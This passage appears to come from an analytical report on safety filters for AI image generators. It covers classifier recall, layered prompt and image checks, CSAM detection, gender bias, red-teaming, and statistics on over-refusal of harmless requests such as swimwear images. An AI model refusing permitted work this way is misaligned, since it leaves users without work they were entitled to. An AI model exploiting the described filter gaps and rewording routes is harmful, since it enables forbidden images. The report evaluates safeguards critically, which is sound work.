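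This helps the people who review the flags, because they see fewer family photographs for every crime they find. But the result does not show how much abuse material both tools missed. A test by fal, a company that hosts image generators, has the same limit. Its reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the new tool's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

### Reasoning from written rules

DALL·E 3's classifier was trained on hundreds of thousands of images to detect one trait, raciness. When OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025, it used a safety reasoning monitor to check the finished image, alongside classifiers for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Ordinary text and image classifiers still checked the request. By September 2026, in Images 2.5, the monitor also checked the request and the uploaded image.

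These monitors are attractive mainly because a company can change their rules without retraining them. OpenAI reports that its reasoning models for text do especially well when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or when a developer has too few examples to train one. It says they also suit cases where a high-quality label with an explanation matters more than speed.

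Nudity fits part of that description, since the context is often subtle, but explicit pictures are plentiful and a user is waiting for the image. According to the technology news site TechInformed, OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still outperform reasoning models on some complex risks, and that the computing power and time reasoning models need can make it impractical to run them on everything. Both points concern text models and may not carry over fully to pictures. Still, OpenAI's description of Images 2.5 lists both dedicated image classifiers and the monitor.

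Outsiders cannot yet tell how much better the monitor detects explicit images than the older classifier did, because OpenAI publishes its recent results for the product as a whole, without a step-by-step table like the one for DALL·E 3.

### Five filters on the same prompts

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, independent researchers Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five simpler filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They collected 6,432 test prompts that reliably lead to forbidden pictures in 14 categories, from pornography and gore to copied logos and political figures.

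The keyword filter is a blocklist. NSFW-T (short for "not safe for work") is a text classifier. NSFW-I is LAION's image classifier, which builds on CLIP, as DALL·E 3's does. Q16 also classifies images, but it works best on offensive content other than pornography. The fifth filter combines the other four. The table shows the share of prompts that still produced at least one forbidden picture in two attempts.

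| Filter | Checks | Explicit pornography | Borderline pornography | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.6% | 92.3% | 79.0% |
| Keyword | Prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 11.9% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 1.3% | 7.3% | 24.7% |
| NSFW-I | Picture | 17.2% | 10.9% | 66.2% |
| Q16 | Picture | 83.4% | 83.7% | 51.0% |
| All four | Both | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.9% |

(The printed average for NSFW-T is 17.0 percent, but its 14 category results average 24.7.)

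Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are generally easier to identify in prompts than in images. That was true for the prompts they tested, where a simple word list beat every other single filter on average. But the test favoured the list, because the researchers wrote it for this benchmark, as existing lists missed many of the benchmark's risks. They had also edited the prompts to make the intended content of each one clear, which made them easier for a word list to catch.

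Qi and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with real users' sexual prompts, which came from a collection with little openly toxic wording. The two studies' results are largely consistent if the ranking of filters depends on how openly people ask for explicit images. Prompt filters stop people who ask openly, and a company needs an output filter for the rest.

The scoring also put the picture filters at a disadvantage, because a prompt filter that recognises a request stops both pictures at once, while a picture filter has to catch each one. If every picture was explicit and the misses were independent, NSFW-I's 17.2 percent would correspond to missing about 9 percent of individual pictures.

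The comparison included no harmless prompts, so it did not measure how often the filters block acceptable requests. A filter that blocked every request would score zero in the table, the best possible result. The combined filter let no pornography through, but it may also block harmless requests, because each request has to pass all four components and word lists are prone to false alarms.

The more dependable finding is that classifiers specialise. NSFW-I cut the rate of explicit pornography from 97.6 to 17.2 percent but barely changed the rate of gore, which went from 67.6 to 67.0 percent. Q16 cut gore to 18.0 percent but let most pornography through. A company therefore can't assume that one image classifier will cover all its content rules. This is another reason for the interest in monitors that work from written policies, though Zhang and colleagues caution that these work well only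 if the policies are carefully written.

### Checking uploaded photographs

Uploads raise a problem that text prompts do not, because the photograph may itself be illegal, or may show a real child.

Companies look first for known abuse images. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a commercial hash-matching service, built with Thorn, that returns a distance for every match, measuring how much the upload differs from the catalogued picture. A resized or compressed copy should have a small distance. The customer has to set the threshold for how large a distance still counts as a match.

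Companies act firmly on a confirmed match because it is strong evidence. When an upload to GPT-4o's image generator matched, OpenAI rejected it, banned the account, and reported the match to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives these reports in the United States. To check pictures without a match, OpenAI ran Thorn's classifier on both uploads and generated images.

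A classifier's estimate is weaker evidence, so a person should check it. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations can use the free tools for detecting new material, including OpenAI's, only if they have a way to review flagged pictures and report them. ROOST develops open-source safety software, including a program for this reviewing and reporting.

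Tech Policy Press counts fewer than five such classifiers on the market and reports that Thorn's and Google's account for the great majority of the use that platforms disclose. If one of them misses a certain kind of image, many services probably miss it too. For years, outsiders couldn't check for these gaps because the makers published almost nothing about accuracy.

In November 2026, OpenAI published detailed test results for its new classifier. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. An abuse image of a Black child was therefore roughly two and a half to four times as likely to be missed. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that this holds only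 if the test images resemble real ones, and that American racial categories describe people's appearance poorly. They add that nobody can say whether other classifiers do better, because their makers release no comparable figures.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator, it did not allow users to edit any realistic picture of a child, even an innocent one. To enforce this, it built a classifier that sorts each upload into one of three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. A picture with both an adult and a child goes in the child group.

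OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images. It found 97 percent of the 1,113 realistic children, missing about 33. It also wrongly labelled about 270 other pictures as children, so 80 percent of its child labels were correct. It recognised only 77.6 percent of adults as adults, partly because OpenAI had deliberately tuned it to label borderline cases as children. Wrongly stopping a young-looking adult from editing a photo does much less harm than allowing edits to a photo of a child.

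The precision depends heavily on the test set, in which more than half of the pictures of people showed children. If only one in ten uploaded photos of people showed a child, and the classifier labelled every adult it missed as a child, about a third of its "child" labels would be right. OpenAI does not report what share of uploaded photos of people actually show children.

### The photograph together with the edit

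A request to change someone's outfit to swimwear is routine when the photo shows a model in a shop's catalogue, but it may be sexual harassment when the photo shows a classmate in a school corridor.

In April 2026, OpenAI described separate classifiers for text and uploaded images in its card for Images 2.0. In September, it added a check to Images 2.5 that analyzes the text and image together and is meant to detect malicious edits. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier product's reasoning monitor could already handle both text and images. OpenAI gives no separate results for the joint check, so its contribution is unknown.

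A joint check can pick up signs of harm, such as a uniform, a private setting or an instruction to remove clothes. Like other filters, it cannot verify consent. For example, a couple may both want a playful picture, while a stalker may upload a studio portrait that looks like a catalogue shot. A company can reduce the risk from the stalker by forbidding sexualised edits of any real person, but it would then have to refuse the couple too.

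### Art, medicine and swimwear

Even if a filter detected bare skin perfectly, its developers would still need a rule for how to handle it. In its moderation tool, OpenAI defines sexual content as "content meant to arouse sexual excitement", along with the promotion of sexual services, and excludes sex education and wellness. This definition is sensible for a human reader, but it depends on the content's purpose, which is often hard to tell from a picture.

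OpenAI's standards for medical nudity differ between its products. The company counted nudity in a medical context among the outputs of early DALL·E 3 that broke its content policy, and used the examples to improve the system. Much of the same material would fall outside the definition used by OpenAI's moderation tool. A company that makes pictures for the public can reasonably be stricter than one that offers a filter to hospitals and schools, but a doctor who wants an illustration of a breast examination may find the stricter rule hard to understand.

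Commercial classifiers have handled images of breast examinations badly. A 2023 investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism, tested them on US National Cancer Institute photographs demonstrating a clinical breast examination. Google's tool gave one photo its highest score for raciness, Microsoft's rated it explicitly sexual with 82 percent confidence, and Amazon's classed it as explicit nudity. Amazon's label correctly identified nudity, since the photo shows a bare breast, but Microsoft's tool misclassified a medical image as sexual.

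Art poses a similar difficulty. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection. All three labelled the same 81 images unsafe. More than half of these dated from 1900 to 1950, and some artistic styles seemed more likely than others to trigger the filters. The study treats artistic nudity as acceptable, so it counts these images as false positives. They would be correct detections under a policy that bans all nudity, so readers need to know which policy a study assumes to interpret its false-positive rate for nudity.

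Filters for explicit images often flag swimwear, even though it contains no nudity. *Large image datasets* (2020) describes a test on the thousand categories of ImageNet, a well-known research collection. A classifier scored each picture on five classes, and the scores for pornography, explicit cartoons and a vague class called "sexy" were added together. The bikini category averaged 0.859 out of 1. A filter that used this total would block many ordinary pictures of beachwear.

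Yet the researchers also found 24 confirmed voyeur pictures from beaches in that category. These were harmful because of how they were taken, and the swimwear was much the same as in the innocent pictures. Changing the threshold would catch or release more of both kinds, because the classifier did not measure what made the voyeur pictures harmful.

### Women's bodies

The categories with the highest scores in *Large image datasets* mostly showed young women. Several later studies have also found that nudity filters flag pictures of women more often. The pictures of women may be more revealing, or the classifier may treat similar pictures differently, and these two explanations call for different remedies.

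The first reason applies to some generators. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's filter sometimes returned a black image for the plain prompt "woman". On a classifier's "sexy" scale, the pictures that did appear averaged 0.11 for women from the UK, and the score reached 0.63 for Latin American women. The researchers also inspected the pictures themselves and found that European and American women mostly appeared in headshots, while pictures of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women accentuated breasts and hips. The filter was partly reacting to a fault in the generator, and a more lenient filter would have let through more sexualised pictures to users who hadn't asked for them.

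Tests on pictures not made by a generator give better evidence about the classifiers. In the study of painted nudes, two of the three classifiers wrongly flagged works showing women significantly more often than works showing men. The investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that commercial classifiers rated photographs of women as racier than comparable photographs of men, even in everyday situations. It is hard to judge whether two photographs are comparable. Convention also plays a part, since many societies treat a woman's bare chest differently from a man's, but it does not explain a higher score for a woman in ordinary clothes.

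Bias in nudity detectors also complicates research. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used a standard detector to compare how much skin newer versions of Stable Diffusion show in pictures of women and men, but acknowledged that such detectors tend to flag women more. A higher count for women could therefore come from the generator, the detector or both. OpenAI faced the same uncertainty when its training filters removed a disproportionate share of pictures of women.

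Bias can also pass between classifiers. OpenAI relabelled the training pictures for DALL·E 3's output classifier with scores from a Microsoft tool, one of those in the 2023 investigation. Choosing a new cut-off by hand would not have removed a bias in the scores. If the tool rates a woman in a swimsuit higher than a man in swimming trunks, any cut-off between the two scores labels only the woman as racy, and the new classifier learns to do the same. Whether this happened is unknown, because OpenAI did not break down the classifier's errors by sex.

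A company could test whether its filter wrongly flags one sex more often by running it on matched pictures of women and men and comparing the false-positive rates at the threshold it actually uses. OpenAI has published results by race, sex and estimated age for its CSAM classifier, but its card for Images 2.5 has no such breakdown for explicit images of adults.

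## How the layers work together and what they cost ordinary users

No filter catches every forbidden picture, so companies run several and block a request if any one of them flags it. A second filter helps only with pictures the first one misses. It can also block harmless requests the first would have allowed.

### What a second filter adds

Suppose one filter misses 10 percent of forbidden images and another misses 20 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second filter misses 20 percent of whatever got past the first, so 2 percent get past both (0.1 × 0.2). The share that gets past both could be as high as 10 percent, if the second filter misses everything the first one misses, or as low as zero, if they never miss the same image.

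Filters tend to make the same mistakes when they use the same evidence, were trained on the same labels or apply the same badly written rule. Combining a prompt check with an image check is promising because one analyzes text and the other analyzes the picture. Some cases are still hard for both, such as a mildly suggestive picture generated from a mildly worded prompt.

In April 2026, OpenAI published enough detail about ChatGPT Images 2.0 to measure how much its safeguards overlap. The company let the model generate 3,112 images from prompts meant to produce forbidden content, and an automated grader judged that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then checked which of the 685 each layer would have caught on its own. The table is calculated from OpenAI's totals.

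| | Image layer caught it | Image layer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt layer caught it** | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| **Prompt layer missed it** | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| **Total** | 598 | 87 | 685 |

Together, the layers caught 658 of the 685 images (96.1 percent) and missed 27. They would have missed about 20 if their mistakes had been independent (87 × 156 / 685), and 87 if the prompt layer had missed everything the image layer missed. The prompt layer did only a little worse on the images that the image layer missed, catching 69 percent of them compared with 77 percent of all the violating images.

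The gap of seven images could also be due to chance, since independent layers would produce one at least that large about 5 percent of the time. Grader errors may account for part of it. If the grader wrongly marked a harmless picture as harmful, both layers would be correct to let it through, but the test would count it as a mistake by both.

The prompt layer is useful even for the 469 images that both layers caught, because it acts before the model generates anything. This saves computing power and, in the case of child abuse images, prevents the illegal picture from being created.

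In Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a language model instead of classifiers for the first check on requests, and the later safety reasoning monitor also works from written policies. This may improve each check, but two models that reason from similar rules could misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way. OpenAI did not publish separate figures for what each layer catches, so outsiders can't tell whether the layers overlap more than before.

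### Fewer forbidden images, lower recall

OpenAI ran the same prompts through the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which it had trained to answer hostile requests with permitted pictures. Thinking mode produced so few violating images that OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect enough to measure recall.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images, before filtering | 22.0% | 6.7% |
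| Of those, caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of those, caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of those, caught by either layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images that both layers missed | 27 | 58 |
| Safe outcomes, out of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Thinking mode cut the share of violating images by a factor of 3.3, but the share of those images that both layers missed rose by a factor of 3.2. As a result, violating images that got through made up almost the same share of all images as without thinking mode. That share was 0.84 percent with thinking mode, and would have been about 0.26 percent if the filters had still caught 96.1 percent of violating images.

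Recall fell because each layer caught less on its own, and the prompt layer's recall fell furthest. Greater overlap between the layers' mistakes doesn't explain the fall. If the mistakes had been independent, about 56 images would have got past both layers in thinking mode, and 58 did.

The most likely reason is that the filters faced harder cases. Blatant requests are easy for a prompt check to recognise, and probably also easy for thinking mode to turn into something harmless. If so, the remaining violating pictures came mostly from less obviously harmful requests. A filter's recall can therefore drop when another part of the product improves, even if the filter is unchanged. The repeated prompts add some uncertainty, because a few difficult ones could account for many of the 58 misses.

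The two versions were about equally safe on this test, so the result doesn't clearly favor built-in or added protection. Thinking mode produced few forbidden images, while the other version produced many but had nearly all of them caught by the filters, a larger share than in thinking mode. If the filters failed, thinking mode would be safer, with 6.7 percent of its images violating the rules compared with 22.0 percent for the other version.

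Thinking mode is also more pleasant to use, because people would more often have received a picture. The filters would have correctly blocked 6 percent of all the images in thinking mode, compared with 21 percent in standard mode. The test prompts were hostile, but someone who breaks a rule by accident would presumably benefit too.

### Sexual and political requests

OpenAI reported its September 2026 results for Images 2.5 by type of request. "Blocked" means the safeguards stopped the prompt or the picture and the user saw no image. The table shows selected categories for the main model.

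| Hostile prompts about | Safe image shown | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Crime and other wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Only about one in ten sexual prompts led to an acceptable picture, so the product's protection against sexual images depends almost entirely on blocking. The published figures don't separate prompts that OpenAI refused before generating a picture from pictures it withheld afterwards, so it is unclear what share of the blocked prompts would have produced an explicit image, though it is at most about 90 percent.

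The proportions are nearly reversed for political prompts. The system may have softened many of these requests, or, as NewsGuard's test suggested, OpenAI's rules may permit most of the requested content.

Across all subjects, the rate of unsafe images shown was 1.64 percent for Images 2.0, 1.09 percent for the main 2.5 model, and 1.41 percent for a second 2.5 model called Flare. Neither 2.5 model's difference from Images 2.0 was statistically significant.

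OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which compares two products on the same prompts and counts only the prompts where their results differ. For a difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, at least six prompts must change, all in the same direction. The percentages for sexual content match four failures for Images 2.0 and one for Images 2.5 in 193 prompts. Even if Images 2.5 had had no failures, the difference would not have been significant. When failures are this rare, a company needs a much larger set of prompts to show that it has reduced them.

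The same test did detect a small rise in the share of prompts that ended in a safe image, from 75.2 to 77.0 percent, and a small fall in the share blocked, from 23.1 to 21.9 percent. OpenAI didn't adjust for the many comparisons it made, so some of its statistically significant results could be due to chance.

### The price of another layer

False alarms accumulate as layers are added. If three layers each wrongly stop 2 percent of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop 5.9 percent (1 − 0.98³). Independence makes the layers effective against misuse, but it also means they block more harmless requests. If all three made their mistakes on the same requests, ordinary users would have only 2 percent of their requests wrongly stopped.

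OpenAI measured this effect on ordinary users in March 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o. It tested the system first with only the checks on prompts and finished images, then with the chat model also able to refuse requests. The tests used conversations by outside testers trying to break the rules, synthetic conversations, and prompts meant to reflect real use.

| Test set | Unsafe results, filters only | Unsafe results, with chat refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with chat refusals |
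|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In the outside testers' conversations, the chat model's refusals prevented about a third of the unsafe results but more than doubled over-refusal, the rejection of permitted requests. If OpenAI calculated the unsafe-result and over-refusal rates from the same total, which it doesn't specify, the chat model wrongly refused about five permitted requests for each unsafe result it prevented in these conversations, and more than eleven in the synthetic ones.

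The tradeoff was better for erotic content. In the outside testers' conversations about it, unsafe results fell from 2.9 to 2.1 percent and over-refusal rose from 8.8 to 11.6 percent. For violent, abusive or hateful images, unsafe results fell from 8.6 to 4.8 percent, but over-refusal rose from 8.3 to 20.5 percent. OpenAI had just relaxed its rules on violence in art and fiction, and the chat model may still have been applying rules closer to the old ones.

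Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends mainly on what they prevent. Three or four unnecessary refusals seem acceptable if they stop one sexual fake of a real person, but excessive if they stop one image of a slightly too gory monster.

On real-world prompts, by contrast, refusals by the chat model changed the rates of unsafe results and over-refusal by only 0.3 percentage points each. Most everyday requests are probably too far from breaking any rule for the chat model to refuse them.

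The unsafe rate on these prompts is puzzling because it was higher than on prompts written to cause trouble. If 7 percent of everything people made with ChatGPT had broken OpenAI's rules, the problem would have been far bigger than the company's card describes. OpenAI chose examples from across its safety categories, so the set probably contains a much larger share of sensitive requests than ordinary use does. The percentages may also cover only the requests that the system should have stopped.

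Safeguards can burden a few users heavily even when the average burden is low. Someone who makes birthday cards may never see a refusal, while a horror illustrator or a swimwear seller requests images close to what the rules prohibit every day.

### Tests with harmless prompts

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how often generators refuse prompts that look dangerous but aren't. They used a language model to write 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories and 1,785 harmful ones. One of the harmless prompts was for a tutorial on using fireworks to blow things up in the video game Minecraft. DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro refused it, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated an image.

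The main test used 1,800 of the harmless prompts, but 900 for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, which the researchers had to test by hand. In the last column, a safe response is either a refusal or a harmless picture.

| Product | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts about sexual subjects refused | Harmful prompts with a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 36.5% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
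| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 68.0% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 34.0% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an image filter | 2.0% | 7.5% | 19.5% |

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would experience. Cheng and colleagues wanted prompts near the boundary, so they kept those that another model, Chameleon, often refused. All five products are also old now. The comparisons between the products are more useful than the rates.

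DALL·E 3 appears twice because it behaved differently in ChatGPT and in the version for developers. In ChatGPT, its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts was 15 percentage points higher, and its rate of refusing harmless prompts was 33 points higher. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI set stricter filters for the general public. The chat model's refusals probably contributed too, given what OpenAI later measured with GPT-4o.

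Across products and categories, systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean identical rankings). Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. A company does face this trade-off when it adjusts a single filter's threshold, but the table shows that companies' systems can also differ in how well they tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The developer version of DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and also responded more safely to harmful ones.

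The clearest case is sexual content, where Imagen 3 refused all of the harmful prompts and the developer version of DALL·E 3 refused 98.5 percent. But Imagen 3 also refused twice as many harmless prompts on the same subjects. Refusing more prompts added very little protection in this test, although it might have added more against prompts with a disguised purpose, which Cheng and colleagues left out.

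Some refusals seemed to have little to do with whether a prompt was harmful. Among prompts about illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 percent of the harmless ones and 67 percent of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro also refused harmless prompts more often. A filter that reacts to alarming words would produce this pattern if the harmless prompts contained more such words.

The researchers also had a language model reword the harmless prompts. For sexual subjects, this cut refusals by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT from 36.5 to 7 percent, but only 66 percent of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning, so the rest could produce pictures users hadn't asked for.

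More recent evidence comes from studies of other subjects. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used neutral descriptions, such as a person sprinting on a track, to test which stereotypes image generators fall back on. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2 percent of 5,493 requests, mostly ones related to race, religion or profession. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture only 0.3 percent of the time.

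The difference is too large to be chance, but Dai and colleagues did not set out to study refusals, and some missing pictures may have technical causes. They also built their prompts from recorded stereotypes, so the wording may have resembled hate speech more than ordinary requests do. Still, their result suggests that a product can handle socially sensitive descriptions with very few refusals, though it does not cover nudity.

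GPT Image 2 still makes mistakes of this kind. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that the model refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. The paper describes the prompt as harmless and the filter as overzealous. This single example doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

### Swimwear sellers and burger adverts

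On Google's developer forum, people who sell swimwear and lingerie complain that the company's generator has become useless for their work. The user who started the thread *Nano Banana Pro* works in the lingerie and sleepwear business and had relied on the tool to avoid photo shoots. The user says it now blocks neutral product pictures and asks Google to restore the settings in place before 20 January. A swimwear designer reports that the filter flagged a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle.

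These complaints don't establish how common the problem is, because satisfied users rarely start such threads and Google's rules may have allowed some of the blocks. They are consistent with the evidence that nudity classifiers react strongly to swimwear and to women's bodies. Several users also describe the same sudden change, which Google could have caused by adjusting a filter's threshold. Companies can change filters quickly to respond to abuse, but a sudden change can also leave a small business without a working tool in the middle of its season.

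One user in the thread wants Google to verify adults' ages and then relax the filters for them. That would help with writing or art meant for adults, but it would not stop fakes, since an adult can misuse a colleague's photograph as easily as a teenager can. Requiring age checks also makes little sense for sellers whose swimwear pictures would be ordinary in a shop window.

Another user recommends switching to Qwen Image 2.0, which has looser restrictions on swimsuits. If over-refusal drives many people to products with weaker safeguards, strict filters lose some of their safety benefit. A single recommendation is weak evidence that this happens often.

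Microsoft's generator has attracted similar criticism. According to Nate's Image Model Arena's *MAI-Image 2.5 contact sheet*, one tester's comparison page, the generator blocked prompts for a 1950s school dance, a 1980s roller disco, and two adverts showing people eating burgers, as well as every prompt in the original fashion and portrait section. According to the error messages, the failures came from the content-safety system of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A filter around the model therefore seems to have blocked the prompts, and the images the tester did receive are little evidence of what the model could have drawn for them.

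### OpenAI sets and marks its own test

OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the prompts and built the grader behind all of its published figures, and those choices affect the results. In the April test, 0.87 percent of the images from Images 2.0 broke the rules and got past both layers. In September, the rate was 1.64 percent. The prompts, grading and configuration may all have changed between the tests, so rates from different system cards can't be compared, and the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the product became less safe.

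In April, OpenAI had the grader judge each image ten times and used the consensus. Repetition reduces random mistakes, but a grader that consistently misses some kind of harm will give the same wrong answer ten times. If the safety monitor misses it too, those images are counted as safe instead of as failures. If there had been 50 such images, for example, the true recall in standard mode would have been 89.5 percent instead of 96.1 percent. OpenAI doesn't say how closely the grader and the monitor are related.

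OpenAI has also changed what it counts as a failure. Both 2026 cards describe a shift from matching images against a list of forbidden categories to judging the harm an image would really do. The aim is sensible, since a picture can fit a forbidden category and hurt nobody, but it gives the company more discretion, and outsiders can't easily check how the company uses that discretion. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its automated labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to a fixed set of hostile prompts.

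Even an accurate failure rate isn't enough to calculate how many harmful images people receive, because that also depends on how often people try to make them. If one in 10,000 of the 3 billion images a week came from a hostile prompt, a failure rate of 1.09 percent would mean about 3,300 harmful images a week. The one-in-10,000 share is invented, and OpenAI doesn't publish the real one.

The most important omission for ordinary users is the rate of over-refusal. OpenAI reported over-refusal for GPT-4o in 2025, but neither 2026 card gives a rate. In the April test, 2,427 images broke no rule. OpenAI could have counted how many of these its filters would have blocked, but it published only how well the filters handled the 685 images that did break a rule.

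### What Google, Microsoft and xAI publish

Google reveals much less about its image safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) covers the generator Nano Banana Pro, and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) covers Nano Banana 2. Both give detailed scores for picture quality, with margins of error. For safety, they describe automated tests, human testers, and evaluators from outside the development team, but report no safety results for the image models.

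| System card | Rate of unsafe results | Effect of separate layers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o images, March 2025 | Yes | With and without chat refusals | Yes |
| OpenAI, Images 2.0, April 2026 | Yes | Prompt and image layers | No |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5, September 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Google, Nano Banana Pro, November 2025 | No | No | No |
| Google, Nano Banana 2, February 2026 | No | No | No |

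For more on safety, Google refers readers to the cards for the underlying Gemini models. It has also released newer generators, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Nano Banana 2.1, updated on 6 October 2026.

Google's cards are more informative than OpenAI's in one respect. They describe safety as built in throughout training and deployment, and they name several measures that act on the model itself. These include filtering the dataset, training on human feedback, and conditional pre-training, which usually means labelling training material so that a model learns to tell wanted from unwanted content. Without measurements, nobody outside Google can judge how much these methods achieve or how much depends on filters outside the model. Either could cause the high rate of missing pictures that Dai and colleagues found.

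The two cards also contain the same list of forbidden content, which covers sexually explicit material and harassment but doesn't mention fakes of real people. It also includes bad medical advice, so Google probably wrote it with chatbots in mind. The list is only a selection from Google's policies, so the omission doesn't mean that the company permits such fakes.

Microsoft's *MAI Image 2 Model Card* also scores picture quality by category. On safety, the company reports that it filtered the training data, had its AI Red Team test the model, and focused its evaluation on the safeguards in the finished products. That focus is reasonable for a hosted service, where users always use the model and its filters together. It is less helpful for comparing built-in and added protections, because testing the whole product doesn't show what the model would draw on its own.

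Microsoft discloses more than OpenAI about how its generator works. The *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) identifies the newer model as a diffusion model, so researchers know that techniques such as erasure and steering could in principle apply to it.

Google's February card compares its new image model with competitors, including xAI's Grok Imagine Image Pro. On overall preference, Google DeepMind scored Grok's pictures at 906 and its own model's at 1,073, or 1,079 when the model could also reason and search the web. It published no comparison of what the two models refuse to draw. Outside tests are a better guide to Grok's limits. In the Tow Center's test, for example, Grok accepted requests to place all fifteen public figures at a protest.

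## Testing before launch

Most figures companies publish about their safeguards come from tests they ran before launch. Many of those tests began as red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a system break its rules. OpenAI's red-teaming of DALL·E 3 in 2023 and GPT-4o's image generator in 2025 shows how this works and how much of it is now automated.

### From a list of risks to a fix

A red-teaming exercise starts with a list of risks, because nobody can test for everything. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI chose weapons, false information, sexual images (including unrequested ones) and bias. It did not focus on some dangers that worry language model developers, such as a system copying itself, because it thought an image generator added little to those dangers. It also drew on its earlier red-teaming of DALL·E 2 and GPT-4. This is a sensible way to begin, though it favours harms that somebody has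 already seen.

Employees know the system best, but outside testers are more likely to try something its builders never considered. OpenAI used both for GPT-4o. Its employees first tested what the model could do without added safeguards, which helped the company decide where outsiders should look. OpenAI then brought in vetted testers from its own Red Teaming Network and from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and let them devise their own tactics.

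Testers should have an early version with some of the safeguards missing. If a filter stops every request, they learn that it works but not what the model would draw if the filter failed. They also need to test the product as customers will use it. DALL·E 3's testers tried the model in both ChatGPT and the version for developers, which sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results.

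Testers have to record the request, the picture and the system version for each failure, or engineers can't tell later whether they have fixed it. One clean retry proves little, because a generator produces a different picture each time. If a request yields a forbidden image one time in five, five retries will all come out clean about a third of the time.

OpenAI changed DALL·E 3 before launch in response to the failures. It added protections for public figures after both outside testers and early users found problems. The early users were a small group in ChatGPT and some trusted people on the chat service Discord. The pictures made from their ordinary requests also showed mostly white, young and female people, a pattern that a deliberate attack might not have revealed. OpenAI had ChatGPT specify more varied people when it rewrote prompts.

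Early versions of the rewriting fix sometimes added people to scenes meant to have none, or gave human features to nonhuman things. Developers therefore have to retest for side effects as well as for the original fault.

### Replaying old conversations

Human testing is slow, and a developer can't bring back every tester each time a filter changes. For GPT-4o, OpenAI turned thousands of conversations from its outside testers into automated tests. Software replayed them against the safeguards and counted how many forbidden images got through and how many requests were wrongly refused.

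Replaying recorded conversations doesn't test what happens when a person is refused and tries something else, so a system may pass every old test and still fail against a new approach. The score will also be too high if engineers fix the system using the same conversations they use to measure it. Developers can avoid this by setting some conversations aside until the fixes are finished.

OpenAI also used its content policies to generate thousands of synthetic conversations, some with uploaded pictures, that covered each part of those policies. For erotic content, it ran 927 synthetic tests and 364 based on human red-teaming. The extra tests are useful because failures are rare. With 364 tests and a failure rate of about 2 percent, the true rate for similar conversations could be from about 1 to 4 percent.

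OpenAI found that the system performed similarly on the human and synthetic conversations and took this as "additional confidence" that its policies were working consistently. The overall rates were fairly close, but on erotic content the filters failed about three times as often in the human conversations as in the synthetic ones (2.9 against 1.0 percent), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. People may be better at getting past the filters than the software that wrote the synthetic tests. Conversations generated from a company's rules also can't reveal a harm that the rules leave out.

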